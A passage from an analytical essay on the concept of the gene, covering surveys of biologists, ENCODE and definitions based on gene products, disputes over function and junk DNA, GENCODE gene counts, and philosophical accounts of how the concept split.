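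This explanation is plausible, but the respondents may also have had a biological reason. An enzyme moving along one strand could in principle copy two distant stretches of it in a single run, but it could never copy parts of both strands in a single run. Biologists who think of a gene as something a cell can transcribe in one run would therefore classify the two cases differently, even if they knew that the cell joins separate RNAs in both. The researchers would have to ask people for their reasons to tell the two explanations apart. Weinberg and Crowley (2009), in *The x-phi(les)*, call Stotz and Griffiths's method "ethological" because it focuses on how biologists classify cases and less on the mental processes behind their choices. Such a method cannot by itself establish Stotz's conclusion about psychology.

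The choice of cases also limits what the survey shows. The researchers picked them because they challenge the classical molecular gene, and *Tracking the Shift to 'Postgenomics'* (Stotz, Bostanci and Griffiths, 2004) uses examples from the survey to illustrate the postgenomic gene. Biologists could disagree about these cases and still agree almost unanimously about most of the sequences they work with every day.

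Recruitment is another possible source of bias. The online material for a developmental biology textbook, Oxford University Press's *So You Think You Know What a Gene Is?*, invited readers, probably including many students, to take part in the survey. The invitation also mentioned that nature offers "some problematic cases", which could have made them more willing to give unconventional answers. If the researchers combined these replies with those of working biologists, the results would describe a mixed and self-selected group.

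The second part of the questionnaire tested Moss's distinction through research plans instead of definitions. It offered four strategies for investigating each of several complex diseases. These ranged from searching for a statistical link between a gene and a trait to giving up on such a link and tracing the causal pathways that lead from genes to the disease in a particular setting. Stotz and her colleagues looked at whether biologists' preferences varied with their backgrounds, and whether they changed between human and animal diseases or between physiological and psychological ones. Her 2009 paper reports no results for this part. The design is still better than asking for a definition, because it connects the concept to something a biologist might do, although choosing a strategy on paper is much easier than carrying it out.

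Machery (2014), in *Experimental Philosophy of science*, argues that studies like these have much to offer the philosophy of science. But as of October 2026 nobody appears to have published a replication of either questionnaire with biologists, teachers or students. The Sydney respondents answered before anyone had published a draft of the human genome, so their views may no longer be typical even of their own departments.

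### From usage to its effects

Waters took part in the project, yet he said in the title of a 2004 paper that competing analyses of gene concepts "cannot be tested by polling scientists". Stotz quotes him as saying that the purpose of analysing a concept is to help reveal the "epistemic virtues and limitations" of a science. An analysis of the gene should clarify, for example, what biologists can and cannot explain in terms of genes. Most biologists could be wrong about that, or might never have considered it.

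The objection is sound but limited. A vote among biologists cannot show which account of the gene gives the best understanding of genetics, but a questionnaire can provide evidence for or against philosophers' claims about how biologists think. Fogle makes such a claim when he says that biologists rely on a stereotype, and Waters's view that molecular biologists share one concept is partly one too. If molecular biologists gave different answers even after agreeing on which product they had in mind, Waters would need to explain why.

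A difference between fields can also have more than one cause. *Experimental philosophy of science* (Griffiths and Stotz 2008) interprets conceptual change as a kind of ecology, in which concepts adapt to the work of particular scientific communities. A survey that found breeders favouring Gene-P would fit this view, but it would fit equally well with breeders having learned the word from different teachers and textbooks. The Sydney questionnaire could help distinguish these explanations because it recorded training and current field separately. If people who change fields also change their answers, the work is probably shaping the concept, whereas habit is the better explanation if they keep their old answers.

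Even a clear answer would not settle whether the variation helps or harms research. Stotz gives a real case that resembles the invented one of the short-tailed mice. Geneticists traced some abnormalities of human limb development to mutations in a gene on chromosome 7. In 2002 Laura Lettice and her colleagues reported that this gene plays no part in the abnormalities. The gene contains a sequence that regulates *sonic hedgehog*, a gene about a million bases away that does help to shape the limbs. Stotz faults neither piece of research, because the first group had correctly located an instrumental gene.

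A questionnaire given to both groups might have shown that they used different concepts, but not whether anyone spent months studying the wrong protein, or whether the looser concept led geneticists to the right part of the chromosome sooner than a search for coding sequences would have. The second phase of the Pittsburgh project came closer to examining such practical effects, but among the public rather than in the laboratory. Working with a centre at the University of Exeter, the team planned to study how the results of genomics reach wider audiences. They expected people to understand the same finding in significantly different ways depending on which concept of the gene was used to present it.

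## Has any new definition brought the concept back together?

While philosophers were asking biologists what they meant by a gene, some biologists tried to write a single definition to cover every case. The best-known attempt came from ENCODE (the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements), a project begun in 2003 to map every functional part of the human genome.

### What ENCODE found in 1 per cent of the genome

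ENCODE started with a pilot on about 30 million bases, or 1 per cent of the genome, in 44 regions. Half of the DNA came from regions that biologists already knew well, and the other half came from regions chosen at random. In *Identification and analysis of functional elements in 1% of the human genome*, the ENCODE Project Consortium (2007) reported that human cells transcribe most of this DNA, although only a little over 1 per cent of the genome codes for protein.

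"Most" refers to first transcripts, which still contain their introns. In a more direct measurement, the researchers washed RNA over tiling arrays, chips that carry short probes spaced along the whole sequence. Only 14.7 per cent of the bases on the chips matched RNA from at least one tissue sample. Nearly two thirds of the transcribed fragments lay outside the exons in GENCODE, the gene catalogue the project was compiling.

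The transcripts also overlapped far more than expected. Of the loci in the catalogue, 42 per cent overlapped another locus, usually one on the opposite strand. The consortium then traced the transcripts of 399 protein-coding loci back towards their starting points in 12 tissues. It got results for 359 loci, and in about half of these some transcripts seemed to include an exon from a neighbouring gene. One transcript from the small intestine joins exons of *DONSON* to exons of *ATP5O*, about 300,000 bases away, and skips two genes in between.

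Some of these links may not be real. When the consortium checked a large sample of the extended transcripts with another method, it confirmed almost 60 per cent. Sequencing verified only five of the 18 that extended more than 100,000 bases, although long transcripts are harder to clone. The pilot found very few new protein-coding genes, and only 2 per cent of tests of predicted coding sequences outside the catalogue succeeded.

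The old catalogue of proteins was therefore nearly complete, but biologists could no longer separate genes by their transcripts. If overlapping transcripts always belong to the same gene, a few long transcripts can join a row of neighbouring genes. Gerstein and colleagues warned that this rule would merge large segments of chromosomes into single genes.

### Starting from the product

Their alternative was to ignore transcripts and start from what the cell finally makes. They wanted a definition that would keep existing genes as genes, apply to viruses and bacteria as well as animals, express one simple idea, fit related terms and let biologists count. It works in four steps:

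1. List the finished products of a region that have a function, whether they are proteins or RNAs.
2. Trace each product back to the DNA that directly encodes it. For a protein, this leaves out introns and the untranslated ends of the messenger RNA.
3. If two proteins share some of this DNA, combine all the DNA for both into one gene. Do the same for RNAs, but keep proteins and RNAs apart.
4. Leave out promoters, enhancers and other regulatory DNA. These and the untranslated ends are "gene-associated" regions, and one region may be associated with several genes.

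Gerstein and colleagues define a gene as the combined DNA that encodes "a coherent set of potentially overlapping functional products". Their example is a hypothetical region that produces three primary transcripts. The cell makes five proteins from two of them and a functional RNA from the third.

| DNA segments | What they encode | Gene |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Proteins that share segments with one another | 1 |
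| D | A protein | 2 |
| E | A protein | 3 |
| X and Y | An RNA | 4 |

The transcripts for D and E share an untranslated leader, so a rule based on shared exons would put them in one gene. Here they are separate genes because no DNA codes for both proteins. X lies in the same DNA as A, and Y in the same DNA as E. If step 3 allowed proteins and RNAs to combine, the RNA would link genes 1, 3 and 4, and the region would have two genes instead of four.

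Leaving regulation out of the definition follows how biologists treat the lac operon, whose three genes share a promoter and an operator but have always counted as three genes. It also removes much of the complexity ENCODE found, because most of the longer protein-coding transcripts differ only in their untranslated ends.

The definition also counts INK4a as one gene, although the cell reads one exon at this locus in two frames and makes two unrelated proteins. Comparing the proteins would give two genes, but Gerstein and colleagues compare the DNA because a mutation in the shared exon can affect both proteins. The same reasoning applies to the phage ΦX174, where gene E lies inside gene D. Taken literally, step 3 turns these two genes into one, which breaks the requirement that existing genes should remain genes.

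A rare product can also make the number of genes unclear. In the earlier example with seven exons, there are three genes, for the proteins P (exons 3 and 4), Q (exon 7) and R (exons 5 and 6). The rare messenger that joins exons 4, 5 and 6 adds a protein S, which shares DNA with both P and R. By the four steps, P, R and S now come from one gene, and the count falls to two. However, Gerstein and colleagues also require that, when no exon is common to all the products, each exon must occur in at least two of them. Exon 3 occurs only in P, so it is unclear whether these proteins come from one gene. If S has no function, step 1 excludes it and the count stays at three.

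The biochemist Larry Moran objected to the whole enterprise within days on his blog, Sandwalk (2007). He already had a definition, "a DNA sequence that is transcribed to produce a functional product", and thought that many of his colleagues had used it for decades. Overlapping genes, splicing and trans-splicing were old news to him, and he suspected that most of ENCODE's extra transcripts were accidents of transcription or errors of splicing. On the imaginary region he would have counted one gene with two proteins where Gerstein and colleagues count two. (He wrote that he meant segments C and D, and a reader later suggested that he must have meant D and E.)

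Moran was right that the exceptions were not new, but ENCODE claimed that they were common. His doubts about the data were a better reply to that claim than his older definition, because the definition would have merged many neighbouring genes if the long transcripts were real. Both definitions also require the product to be functional. Gerstein and colleagues acknowledged that they had moved the hard question from "what is a gene?" to "what is a function?", and that some transcripts may be noise.

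### Genes as parts of networks

Ten years later Portin and Wilkins proposed a definition meant less for counting genes than for addressing the popular belief that a gene acts by itself to produce a trait. Many gene products only switch other genes on or off, and biologists call the resulting system a gene regulatory network. A mutation in one gene in the network can strengthen or weaken the effect of a mutation in another, so the same allele may have a severe effect in one family and a mild one in the next.

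Portin and Wilkins define a gene as a DNA sequence, possibly in several pieces, that specifies one or more RNAs or proteins. A regulatory network must trigger the production of these molecules, which must either take part in such a network or be its output, as haemoglobin is. They admit that this definition is "slightly cumbersome" and invite others to improve it.

Researchers often compare the genomes of many people to find places where a difference in DNA goes with a difference in a trait. Portin and Wilkins would not call such a place a gene until someone shows that it specifies an RNA or protein. Many of these places turn out to be purely regulatory, which they say should count "only as part of genes". The enhancer behind the short-tailed mice would then be part of *T*, the distant gene it controls, although it lies inside *N*. This is hard to reconcile with their definition, which describes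 a gene by what it specifies, since the enhancer specifies none of *T*'s product.

The proposal also conflicts with their own account of why biologists cannot give up the word. They say that several fields need it for the instrumental gene, but their definition would rule out that use until someone finds a product. Orgogozo, Peluffo and Morizot (2016), in *The "Mendelian Gene" and the "Molecular Gene"*, had argued the year before that biology needs both concepts. In that paper, a Mendelian gene requires a difference in DNA that goes with a difference in a trait, whereas a molecular gene requires transcription. When researchers delete the tip of a yeast chromosome, the cell stops dividing, even though the tip contains no molecular genes. The deletion is a heritable difference with a clear effect, but a definition that mentions only products does not cover it.

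They also report a question from an online science forum: how can someone share 98 per cent of their genes with a chimpanzee and 60 per cent with a banana, but only half with their own daughter? The chimpanzee and banana figures are about molecular genes, while the half is about the alleles that a parent passes on. Portin and Wilkins's definition would not help the questioner much, because geneticists would still need a word for what the daughter inherits.

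Their definition is a weaker rule for counting genes than that of Gerstein and colleagues, because it requires a gene's products to be "sequence-related" without specifying how closely. INK4a could count as one gene or two, since its two messenger RNAs share an exon but its two proteins have no sequence in common.

The philosopher Eva Neumann-Held had taken the importance of context much further around 2000. According to Portin and Wilkins, she and Paul Griffiths used "gene" to mean a process rather than a piece of DNA. In their usage, a gene is the recurring series of events by which cells make a particular polypeptide at a particular time and place. This definition includes everything that is hard to fit into definitions based on DNA, such as distant enhancers, the proteins that control splicing, and RNA editing, because all of these are part of the process.

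Portin and Wilkins object that the process gene excludes genes whose product is RNA, and that it has nothing to do with the transmission of traits from parent to offspring, which was why Johannsen needed the word. The first problem is easy to fix by replacing "polypeptide" with "product", as biologists did with the 1960s definition. The objection about heredity is more serious. Breeders and geneticists can map a stretch of DNA and follow it through a family, and they would need another word for it if "gene" meant a series of events in a cell.

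### What counts as a function?

The definitions of Gerstein, Moran and, to some extent, Portin and Wilkins depend on telling functional products from useless ones. Portin and Wilkins would not use the name "gene" for DNA that yields a noncoding RNA without a biological function. In its 2007 report, the ENCODE consortium carefully distinguished a molecule's biochemical function (what it directly does) from its biological role (the consequences for the organism), and noted that large-scale experiments nearly always measure only biochemical function.

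After extending its work to the whole genome, the ENCODE consortium reported in *An Integrated Encyclopedia of DNA Elements in the Human Genome* (2012) that its data had let it "assign biochemical functions for 80% of the genome". The figure covered DNA that cells transcribe, DNA that regulatory proteins attach to, and DNA with certain kinds of packaging or chemical marks. Many journalists reported that ENCODE had disproved the existence of large amounts of "junk DNA", which has no function and does no harm. As *The Case for Junk DNA* recounts, critics soon replied that the claim depended on an extremely loose definition of function.

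The critics rely on a distinction from the philosophy of biology between a piece of DNA's causal role, which is whatever it does, and its selected effect, which is the activity that explains why natural selection has kept it. *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* compares ENCODE's usage to saying, after a car has hit a pedestrian, that the bonnet's function is to injure pedestrians and the pedestrian's function is to dent bonnets. Transcription can likewise be accidental, when the cell's machinery attaches to a sequence that resembles a promoter by chance.

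Selection leaves traces that biologists can measure. If a sequence matters, harmful mutations in it tend to disappear from the population, so it changes more slowly over evolutionary time than DNA that is free to vary. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* reports that such studies estimate the functional share of the genome at 3 to 15 per cent, far below 80 per cent.

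Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, defended ENCODE by questioning the baseline used to judge whether a sequence has changed slowly. The baseline must be DNA that is not under selection, and biologists often use the remains of transposons, sequences that once copied themselves around the genome. Mattick and Dinger call this circular because it assumes that these remains have no function. If some are functional, they too have changed slowly, and biologists who use them as a baseline will miss other functional DNA. Mattick and Dinger add that regulatory sequences can change more freely than protein-coding ones and still work.

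These are fair reasons to treat the lower estimates with caution, but they do not support 80 per cent. Supporting that figure would require separate evidence that the DNA between 15 and 80 per cent does something for the organism. *Genomic indicators of gene function* treats "junk" as the null hypothesis, so a researcher who claims a function has to demonstrate it. ENCODE's later language is also more modest. *Perspectives on ENCODE*, from 2020, describes nearly a million "candidate" regulatory elements in the human genome that "may serve functional roles".

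The choice between the two senses can greatly change the number of genes. Suppose a cell makes 20 different, non-overlapping RNAs from a region, and only three have ever affected survival or reproduction. Gerstein's steps give 20 RNA genes if any biochemical activity is a function, but three if only selected effects are. Neither sense suits every purpose. An evolutionary biologist has good reason to ignore the other 17, but a cancer researcher may need to study one of them if a mutation makes it harmful.

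### Counting genes without a definition

Database curators have to name genes while this argument continues. In 2002, the committee that approves human gene names adopted a definition that Orgogozo and colleagues found still in use in 2016. It defines a gene as "a DNA segment that contributes to phenotype/function". Where nobody has demonstrated a function, curators may rely on sequence, transcription or resemblance to known genes. Read literally, this makes an enhancer a gene, since it contributes to a phenotype, and a transcript with no known use can also qualify. The definition still works for curators because they need a rule for assigning names more than a theory of the gene.

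The Gene Sweepstake, a bet on the number of human genes, needed a stricter definition. Under its rules, alternatively spliced transcripts belonged to one gene even if they gave different proteins. In 2003 the organisers counted only protein-coding genes, because biologists knew too little about the others. Estimates of the total ranged from 50,000 to 100,000 in the 1980s and fell to between 30,000 and 40,000 when the first drafts of the genome appeared in 2001.

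The number of protein-coding genes has since settled just below 20,000. The table combines figures from *GENCODE 2025* (Mudge, Carbonell-Sala and colleagues, 2024) with GENCODE's statistics for release 50, which came out in June 2026. Long noncoding RNAs are the longer RNAs that the cell does not translate into protein.

| GENCODE release | Protein-coding genes | Long noncoding RNA genes |
|---|---|---|
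| 41 (April 2022) | 19,370 | 19,095 |
| 47 (October 2024) | 19,433 | 35,934 |
| 50 (June 2026) | 19,442 | 35,885 |

Rival catalogues list similar numbers of protein-coding genes. In a comparison made before GENCODE greatly expanded its list of noncoding genes, CHESS had 19,839 protein-coding genes, RefSeq 19,884 and GENCODE 19,419. The catalogues differ more in the transcripts they list for those genes, and RefSeq had about 30 per cent more protein-coding transcripts than CHESS. For users who need a single standard, GENCODE and RefSeq have chosen one identical transcript for each gene, and *Ensembl 2025* reports that this set covers more than 99 per cent of human protein-coding genes.

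The totals depend heavily on what is counted as a gene. Release 50 has 78,733 "genes", but these include 14,702 pseudogenes and 19 entries that GENCODE labels as artefacts. The count of protein-coding genes leaves out 665 "readthrough" genes, whose transcripts run through two or more neighbouring genes. If curators merged those neighbours, as the shared-exon rule would require, the count could fall by hundreds. The transcript count is much less settled than the gene count. *Opportunities for RNA sequencing in physiology* gives 78,691 genes and 507,365 transcripts for release 49, of September 2025. Release 50, nine months later, has only 42 more genes but 27 per cent more transcripts, for a total of 644,292.

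GENCODE nearly doubled its count of human long noncoding RNA genes between 2022 and 2024 by adopting long-read sequencing, which reads much longer stretches of RNA in one piece. This added 17,931 genes, according to *GENCODE: massively expanding the lncRNA catalog*, which cites signs of selection, well-formed promoters and links to trait-affecting variants as evidence that the additions matter. In December 2025, Moran complained on Sandwalk that a new paper had repeated the claim that humans have more of these genes than protein-coding ones without mentioning that biologists dispute it. Mudge and colleagues concede that most of the transcripts anyone has annotated, or could annotate, have no clear function. By Gerstein's definition or Moran's, many of the 35,885 long noncoding RNA genes in the catalog are therefore at best candidate genes.

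GENCODE's curators also have to use judgement when deciding whether a gene codes for a protein, and they say they decide on the balance of probability. For example, *MYH16* once coded for a jaw-muscle protein, but a two-base deletion disabled it in humans, and for years curators listed it as a pseudogene. They now list it as protein-coding because human cells make a shortened protein from it, though nobody knows what that protein does. *URAD* codes for an enzyme in a chemical pathway that humans have lost, and nobody has found the human protein. Curators have kept it as protein-coding because its reading frame is intact and cells transcribe it.

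Gerstein and colleagues left regulatory regions out of their definition of the gene, but the GENCODE catalogue is now adding them. It marks a "promoter window" of 1,000 bases in front of each protein-coding gene, and it plans to link genes to their enhancers in what Mudge and colleagues, including Gerstein, call the "extended gene". The plan is compatible with Gerstein's earlier definition if the added DNA is only gene-associated, not part of the gene. But "extended gene" is a looser phrase, and users may reasonably take the promoter to be part of the gene.

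### Small reading frames

The largest open question about protein-coding genes concerns very short ones. A typical experiment using Ribo-seq, which sequences only the RNA that ribosomes are translating, finds thousands of translated reading frames that no catalogue lists as coding. GENCODE and its partners compiled an agreed list of 7,264 of them, but accepted only ten as new protein-coding genes while compiling it.

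The main reason for their caution is evolutionary. If a small protein matters, selection should preserve its amino acids, but very few of the 7,264 frames show this pattern when mammalian genomes are compared. Most exist only in humans and their closer primate relatives. Translating a frame can also be useful even when the resulting protein is not. Some short frames lie in front of a gene's main coding sequence, and when ribosomes translate them, they make more or less of the main protein. This effect is a function, and selection may preserve the frame because of it.

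Evidence that the small proteins exist has been growing. Cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface for the immune system to inspect. Mudge and colleagues report preliminary support of this kind for more than 1,000 translations, but they do not consider it sufficient by itself, because a cell also displays fragments of proteins that do nothing. GENCODE (2026) was adding these data to its annotation of the small frames, but the number of protein-coding genes had risen by only nine since October 2024.

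Even if researchers show that one of these small proteins has a function, they must still decide whether it adds a gene. If the short reading frame and the main coding sequence lie in the same messenger RNA without overlapping, Gerstein's definition gives two genes, because the two proteins share no coding DNA. Moran, who defines a gene as the region that the cell transcribes, would count one gene with two products.

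## Why did the concept split, and did the splitting do harm?

By 1966, eleven years before anyone reported splicing, geneticists had described the gene in at least 16 ways. In a history of the subject, Elof Carlson listed them, from "an undefined unit" to a linear segment of nucleic acid. Philip Kitcher (1982) quoted the list at the start of *Genes*, a paper on how scientific concepts change. Many of the 16 were rival guesses about a single thing rather than several working concepts in use side by side.

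New discoveries only partly explain why the gene concept split, because a discovery does not determine how people use a word afterwards. After Benzer separated the units of function, recombination and mutation, geneticists kept "gene" for the unit of function. But after other researchers found splicing and distant enhancers, biologists went on using the word for several things. Kitcher, Marcel Weber and Ingo Brigandt have each tried to explain changes of this kind.

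### Several ways to fix what a word refers to

Kitcher was answering Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, philosophers who had claimed that scientists before and after a major change in theory may be talking about different things. If that were true of genetics, Crick could not have corrected Morgan about genes, because they would have been talking about different things.

In Kitcher's account, each use of a scientific term goes back to an event that linked the term to something in the world. A scientist may have applied the term to a thing they were handling, or to whatever fits a description. Most speakers intend to mean what their colleagues mean, so they rely on an event in which someone else made the link. A term's reference potential is the set of such events that its users accept.

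Speakers also have aims that can conflict. They want to follow common usage, to pick out a natural kind (a group of things that belong together in nature, such as tigers), and to mean something they can specify. A geneticist who defines a gene by a test prioritizes the last aim and accepts that the test may group unlike things together. Kitcher defends such operational definitions because he thinks they are often sensible early in research, when ideas about the real kinds are still too uncertain to rely on.

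Bateson's disagreement with Morgan is a good example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the example to Richard Burian, but it fits Kitcher's account equally well. Morgan's group described the gene partly as "a segment of a chromosome", while Bateson rejected the chromosome theory. Both men followed heritable differences through crosses, and chromosome segments caused those differences, whatever Bateson believed. They could disagree because they were talking about the same things.

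People who fix a term's reference in several ways assume that all of those ways pick out the same thing. If research proves them wrong, they may give up some of the ways, as geneticists did when they stopped defining a gene by recombination. Or they may divide into groups that accept different ways, and the term splits. Kitcher points out that a concept can change completely through a series of such steps, even though each step keeps something of the previous concept.

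The idea of a reference potential explains how a term can split but not when it will. For example, it doesn't explain why geneticists narrowed the term "gene" after Benzer's work but not after the discovery of splicing. Brigandt (2004), in *An alternative to Kitcher's theory of conceptual progress*, also objects that the idea is hard to apply to concrete cases.

Kitcher's view of the outcome changed too. In 1982 he argued that molecular biology had refined the concept of the gene. Ten years later, in a remark that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he called a gene "anything a competent biologist chooses to call a gene".

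### Material that can be divided in many ways

Weber (2005), in *Reference and Conceptual Change*, starts from Kitcher's account but puts more weight on what geneticists study. He uses the term "floating reference" for a gradual and continual change in what a word refers to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he finds that "gene" first covered anything with the right effects in a Mendelian cross. The chromosome theory narrowed the term by adding requirements. Geneticists then extended it to bacteria and viruses, and later narrowed it again to DNA that determines the sequence of a protein. Biologists today disagree about whether regulatory DNA is part of a gene.

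Weber attributes the split to the variation that evolution creates in genetic material. Some stretches of DNA share a causal power, such as serving as a template for a protein, but they need not be exactly alike, and biologists can group them in more than one way. Their choice depends on their methods and interests. He compares genes to species in this respect.

The extension of the word "gene" to bacteria shows what he means. Bacteria do not form egg and pollen cells, so they cannot produce Mendel's ratios as peas do. In a later paper, Weber says that the question of whether bacteria contain anything of the same kind as the genes of higher organisms once had no determinate answer. A biologist could have reserved the word for factors that follow Mendel's ratios, or applied it to anything that a cell copies and that makes a heritable difference. Biologists chose the wider use, but the facts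 about bacteria did not force them to. Weber cautions that disagreement among speakers does not prove that a question has no answer, because people also disagree about matters of fact.

However, variation in the material cannot be the whole explanation. Genes were just as varied in the early 1960s, when most geneticists agreed on a single definition, as they were 20 years later. Over that time, what biologists could detect changed, and so did what they wanted to know. A concept can also split when the things it describes did not evolve. Chemists use at least three concepts of an acid, each useful for different reactions: a substance that releases hydrogen ions in water, one that gives up a proton, and one that accepts a pair of electrons.

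### What biologists want from the concept

In *The epistemic goal of a concept*, Brigandt argues that Kitcher describes which ways of referring to genes came into use but not why it was reasonable to adopt them. A new discovery is not reason enough, because scientists regularly learn new facts about genes without changing the definition. Brigandt therefore divides a concept into three parts. Its reference is what the concept picks out. Its inferential role is the inferences and explanations that make it useful in practice. Its epistemic goal is what a scientific community is trying to predict, explain or discover by using it.

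| | Classical gene | Classical molecular gene |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic goal | To predict patterns of inheritance | To explain how genes bring about their molecular products |
| Inferential role | Rules about linkage, recombination, segregation and dominance | The steps from DNA to messenger RNA to polypeptide, the genetic code, and the control of transcription |
| Reference | Segments that make a heritable difference to a trait | Segments that code for a product |

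Brigandt argues that a change in a concept's inferential role is rational if the new role serves the concept's goal better than the old one did, and that any resulting change in reference is rational too. This standard is hard to apply to the gene concept because its goal also changed. The classical molecular gene came with the goal of molecular biologists, so judging it by that goal automatically favors it over the older concept.

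Brigandt's solution is to judge each change to the gene concept by the goal scientists had just before they made it. Classical geneticists wanted to predict inheritance, which partly meant understanding genes as units of function. Findings from the 1940s and 1950s, such as the link between genes and enzymes, improved that understanding, so it was reasonable to build them into the concept. Geneticists then concentrated on function, since they already had a good account of inheritance. By that new standard, it was reasonable in the 1960s and 1970s to add the genetic code, reading frames and promoters.

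The first step is the weakest. Brigandt himself says that by the 1930s the classical concept already predicted inheritance fairly well without any agreed view of what genes are made of. Knowing that a gene affects an enzyme added little to those predictions, so the step counts as rational only if understanding what genes do in the body was already a goal. That is plausible, since Morgan and his students hoped to explain development. But the verdict then depends on how broadly a philosopher describes the goal, and somebody who knows how the concept later changed can easily choose a description that makes each step look sensible.

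His account does better at explaining why the new concept did not replace the old one. Population geneticists still have a goal much like that of the classical geneticists, which a definition based on coding sequences would serve less well. Brigandt thinks the varying use of the word "gene" within molecular biology today helps research, because all the uses serve the same general goal of explaining how DNA contributes to a cell's products. He therefore opposes calls to abandon the word.

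### Translating between the concepts

Rules for translating statements about one concept into statements about another would be useful even if the concepts serve different tasks. Philosophers have debated since the late 1960s whether such rules exist, under the heading of reduction. In the standard model, one theory reduces to another if its laws follow logically from the other's, with "bridge principles" connecting their terms. Kenneth Schaffner argued that classical genetics, once corrected, reduces to molecular genetics in this way because its genes are DNA sequences. David Hull replied that the terms do not match one to one. For example, an allele can be dominant because one working copy makes enough enzyme, or because it produces a faulty protein that interferes with the normal one. The same molecular mechanism can also have different effects in different crosses. Kitcher (1984) added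 that classical genetics has no real laws to derive, and that no bridge principle can state in molecular terms what it is to be a gene. Waters found a more modest connection: both fields explain differences between organisms by differences in their genes. Hull's and Kitcher's objections are convincing against general translation rules, but a biologist can still find out what a particular classical gene is in molecular terms.

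Fly researchers did this for the genes that organise the fly embryo. A typical search goes as follows:

1. Researchers look for mutant flies whose embryos develop abnormally, and use crosses to check that the defect follows Mendel's ratios. At this stage the gene is only whatever makes the difference.
2. They measure how often the defect recombines with known traits, which gives the gene a place on the linkage map.
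3. They match that place to a visible band on the chromosome. A visibly broken or rearranged chromosome that causes the same defect can show them where to look.
4. They cut up DNA from that region with restriction enzymes, which bacteria produce as a defence against viruses. They put the pieces into bacteria, which copy them as they multiply. Biologists call this molecular cloning.
5. They sequence the pieces, compare mutant with normal flies, and look for RNA that the cell makes from the region.
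6. As a check, they can put the normal DNA into mutant flies and see whether the offspring develop normally.

The search starts with the classical gene and ends with a molecular one, and a location links the two. Brigandt credits Weber with showing that biologists needed both concepts to identify and sequence genes for the first time. The two concepts pick out overlapping, though not identical, stretches of DNA, so a result about one can guide a search for the other.

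Location carries over from one concept to the other much more reliably than function does. After cloning a gene, researchers often learn that cells in many tissues use it at different times, so the defect that led them to it was a poor guide to its function. The nearest coding sequence may also be the wrong one if the mutation lies in an enhancer, as in the human limb abnormalities that geneticists first attributed to a gene on chromosome 7. Step 6 could expose this mistake in a fly, because a normal copy of the wrong gene's coding sequence would not cure the defect.

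### Would biology be better off without the word?

Biologists and philosophers have often suggested replacing "gene", or at least adding more exact terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists proposals by Brosius and Gould (1992) for the study of genome evolution, by Scherrer and Jost (2007) for gene regulation, and by Keller and Harel (2007) for whole biological systems. These critics find the word untidy and also misleading, because it suggests a separate unit with a fixed job and makes the mistaken idea of a "gene for" a complex trait sound natural. None of the proposed vocabularies has displaced "gene", and researchers at the forefront of biology still describe their results in terms of genes.

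A more moderate proposal, selective eliminativism, is to drop a split term only in discussions where it causes trouble. Its supporters give two signs of trouble. One is that the term plays many different roles in theory, so people are likely to mean slightly different things by it. The other is that an argument's conclusion depends heavily on what the term means.

Selective eliminativists don't think careful definitions are enough. In 2005, for example, the philosopher Mathias Frisch argued that classical electrodynamics, the theory of charged particles and their fields, is inconsistent. He explained what he meant by a theory, but critics who understood the term slightly differently still told him he was wrong. Selective eliminativists conclude that the two sides agreed about nearly all the physics and could have avoided the dispute by not using the theory's name.

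The word "gene" can cause trouble in the question "How many genes do humans have?" because the answer depends almost entirely on what the word means, and database curators, evolutionary biologists and RNA researchers use it for different purposes. We could instead ask how many protein-coding loci a particular catalogue lists, and lose little. The word doesn't cause this trouble when a fly breeder reports a new gene for eye colour, because other breeders know which test the report relies on.

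Supporters of this view also expect most scientific terms to split, and list some 20 candidates, including "species", "memory", "intelligence" and "acid". They argue that scientists introduce a term when they know only a small part of what they will later study, then extend it to new phenomena that are closely similar but not identical. This describes the gene's history well, from Mendel's peas to enhancers. But the list is weak evidence of how often terms split, because nobody has counted those that haven't.

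Critics have questioned both the advice and its name. Marc Ereshefsky, a philosopher of biology, once wanted biologists to stop using the word "species". By 2010 he had changed his mind, because the word was established in teaching, field guides and the law, and he thought careful use would prevent confusion. A selective eliminativist can agree that the word should stay in the law but deny that careful use is enough to prevent confusion in a close theoretical argument.

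Ramsey, in *What Eliminative Materialism Isn't*, objects to using "eliminativism" for the view that a kind should be divided into several. Eliminative materialism is the much more radical view that beliefs and other mental states of everyday psychology do not exist. Ramsey finds it ironic that people who warn against putting different things under one label do so themselves when they call both views eliminativism. This is a fair criticism of the name, but it does not affect the advice about confusing terms.

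Both sides broadly agree that a field should keep a split term if it helps the field achieve its aims and drop it if it does not. The best-known argument that "gene" does help comes from the historians of science Hans-Jörg Rheinberger and Staffan Müller-Wille, who hold that the word is useful because it is vague. Researchers in a new field can adapt it to their needs, while people in distant fields can still connect their work with it.

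The cloning of fly genes supports part of this argument. Researchers could start looking for a gene before they knew whether it was a coding sequence, a regulatory one or something else, and a stricter term would have made them guess. But they could connect the crosses with the DNA because both methods led to the same place on a chromosome, not because the term was vague. An equally vague term would connect fields in name only if they had no such shared object to study.

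Griffiths and Stotz describe another benefit. When scientists have several independent ways to study what they take to be the same thing, they can use results from one to challenge the assumptions behind another. Goldschmidt and Benzer both challenged the classical gene this way. Recombination inside a gene was a surprise only because geneticists thought recombination and function identified the same unit. If they had used two words from the beginning, they might have had less reason to check whether the units were the same.

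The benefits for fly genetics are well documented, but the evidence of harm is harder to assess. It consists of individual cases, such as the limb abnormalities, and public misunderstanding. Nobody appears to have measured how much research time biologists have lost by using one word for several concepts. There is a good case for biologists to keep the word and say which concept they mean whenever a conclusion depends on it, because they can look up a sequence or repeat a cross. The case is weaker in public discussion, because somebody who reads about a newly discovered gene for a disease usually cannot tell which concept the researchers used.

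### Four conditions for splitting

Kitcher, Weber and Brigandt each explain part of why the gene concept split. Combined with the history of the gene, their accounts suggest four conditions that together lead a term to split. None of the three philosophers proposed this list, which is this report's own reading of the history.

1. **Several criteria fix the term and agree on early cases.** This is Kitcher's starting point, and it held for the classical gene, although not perfectly. Portin says that geneticists regarded the gene as the unit of mutation, but Kitcher argues that most of them, including Muller, thought a mutation changes only part of a gene. The criteria also depended on one another. Many segments on different chromosomes affect a fly's eye colour, and a purely functional definition could have called them all one scattered gene. Morgan's group counted them separately because crosses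 could separate them.

2. **New methods find cases where they disagree.** Benzer did so with phage crosses, and later researchers with electron microscopes. Weber's account explains why there were so many such cases to find, since evolution had no reason to keep the criteria in step.

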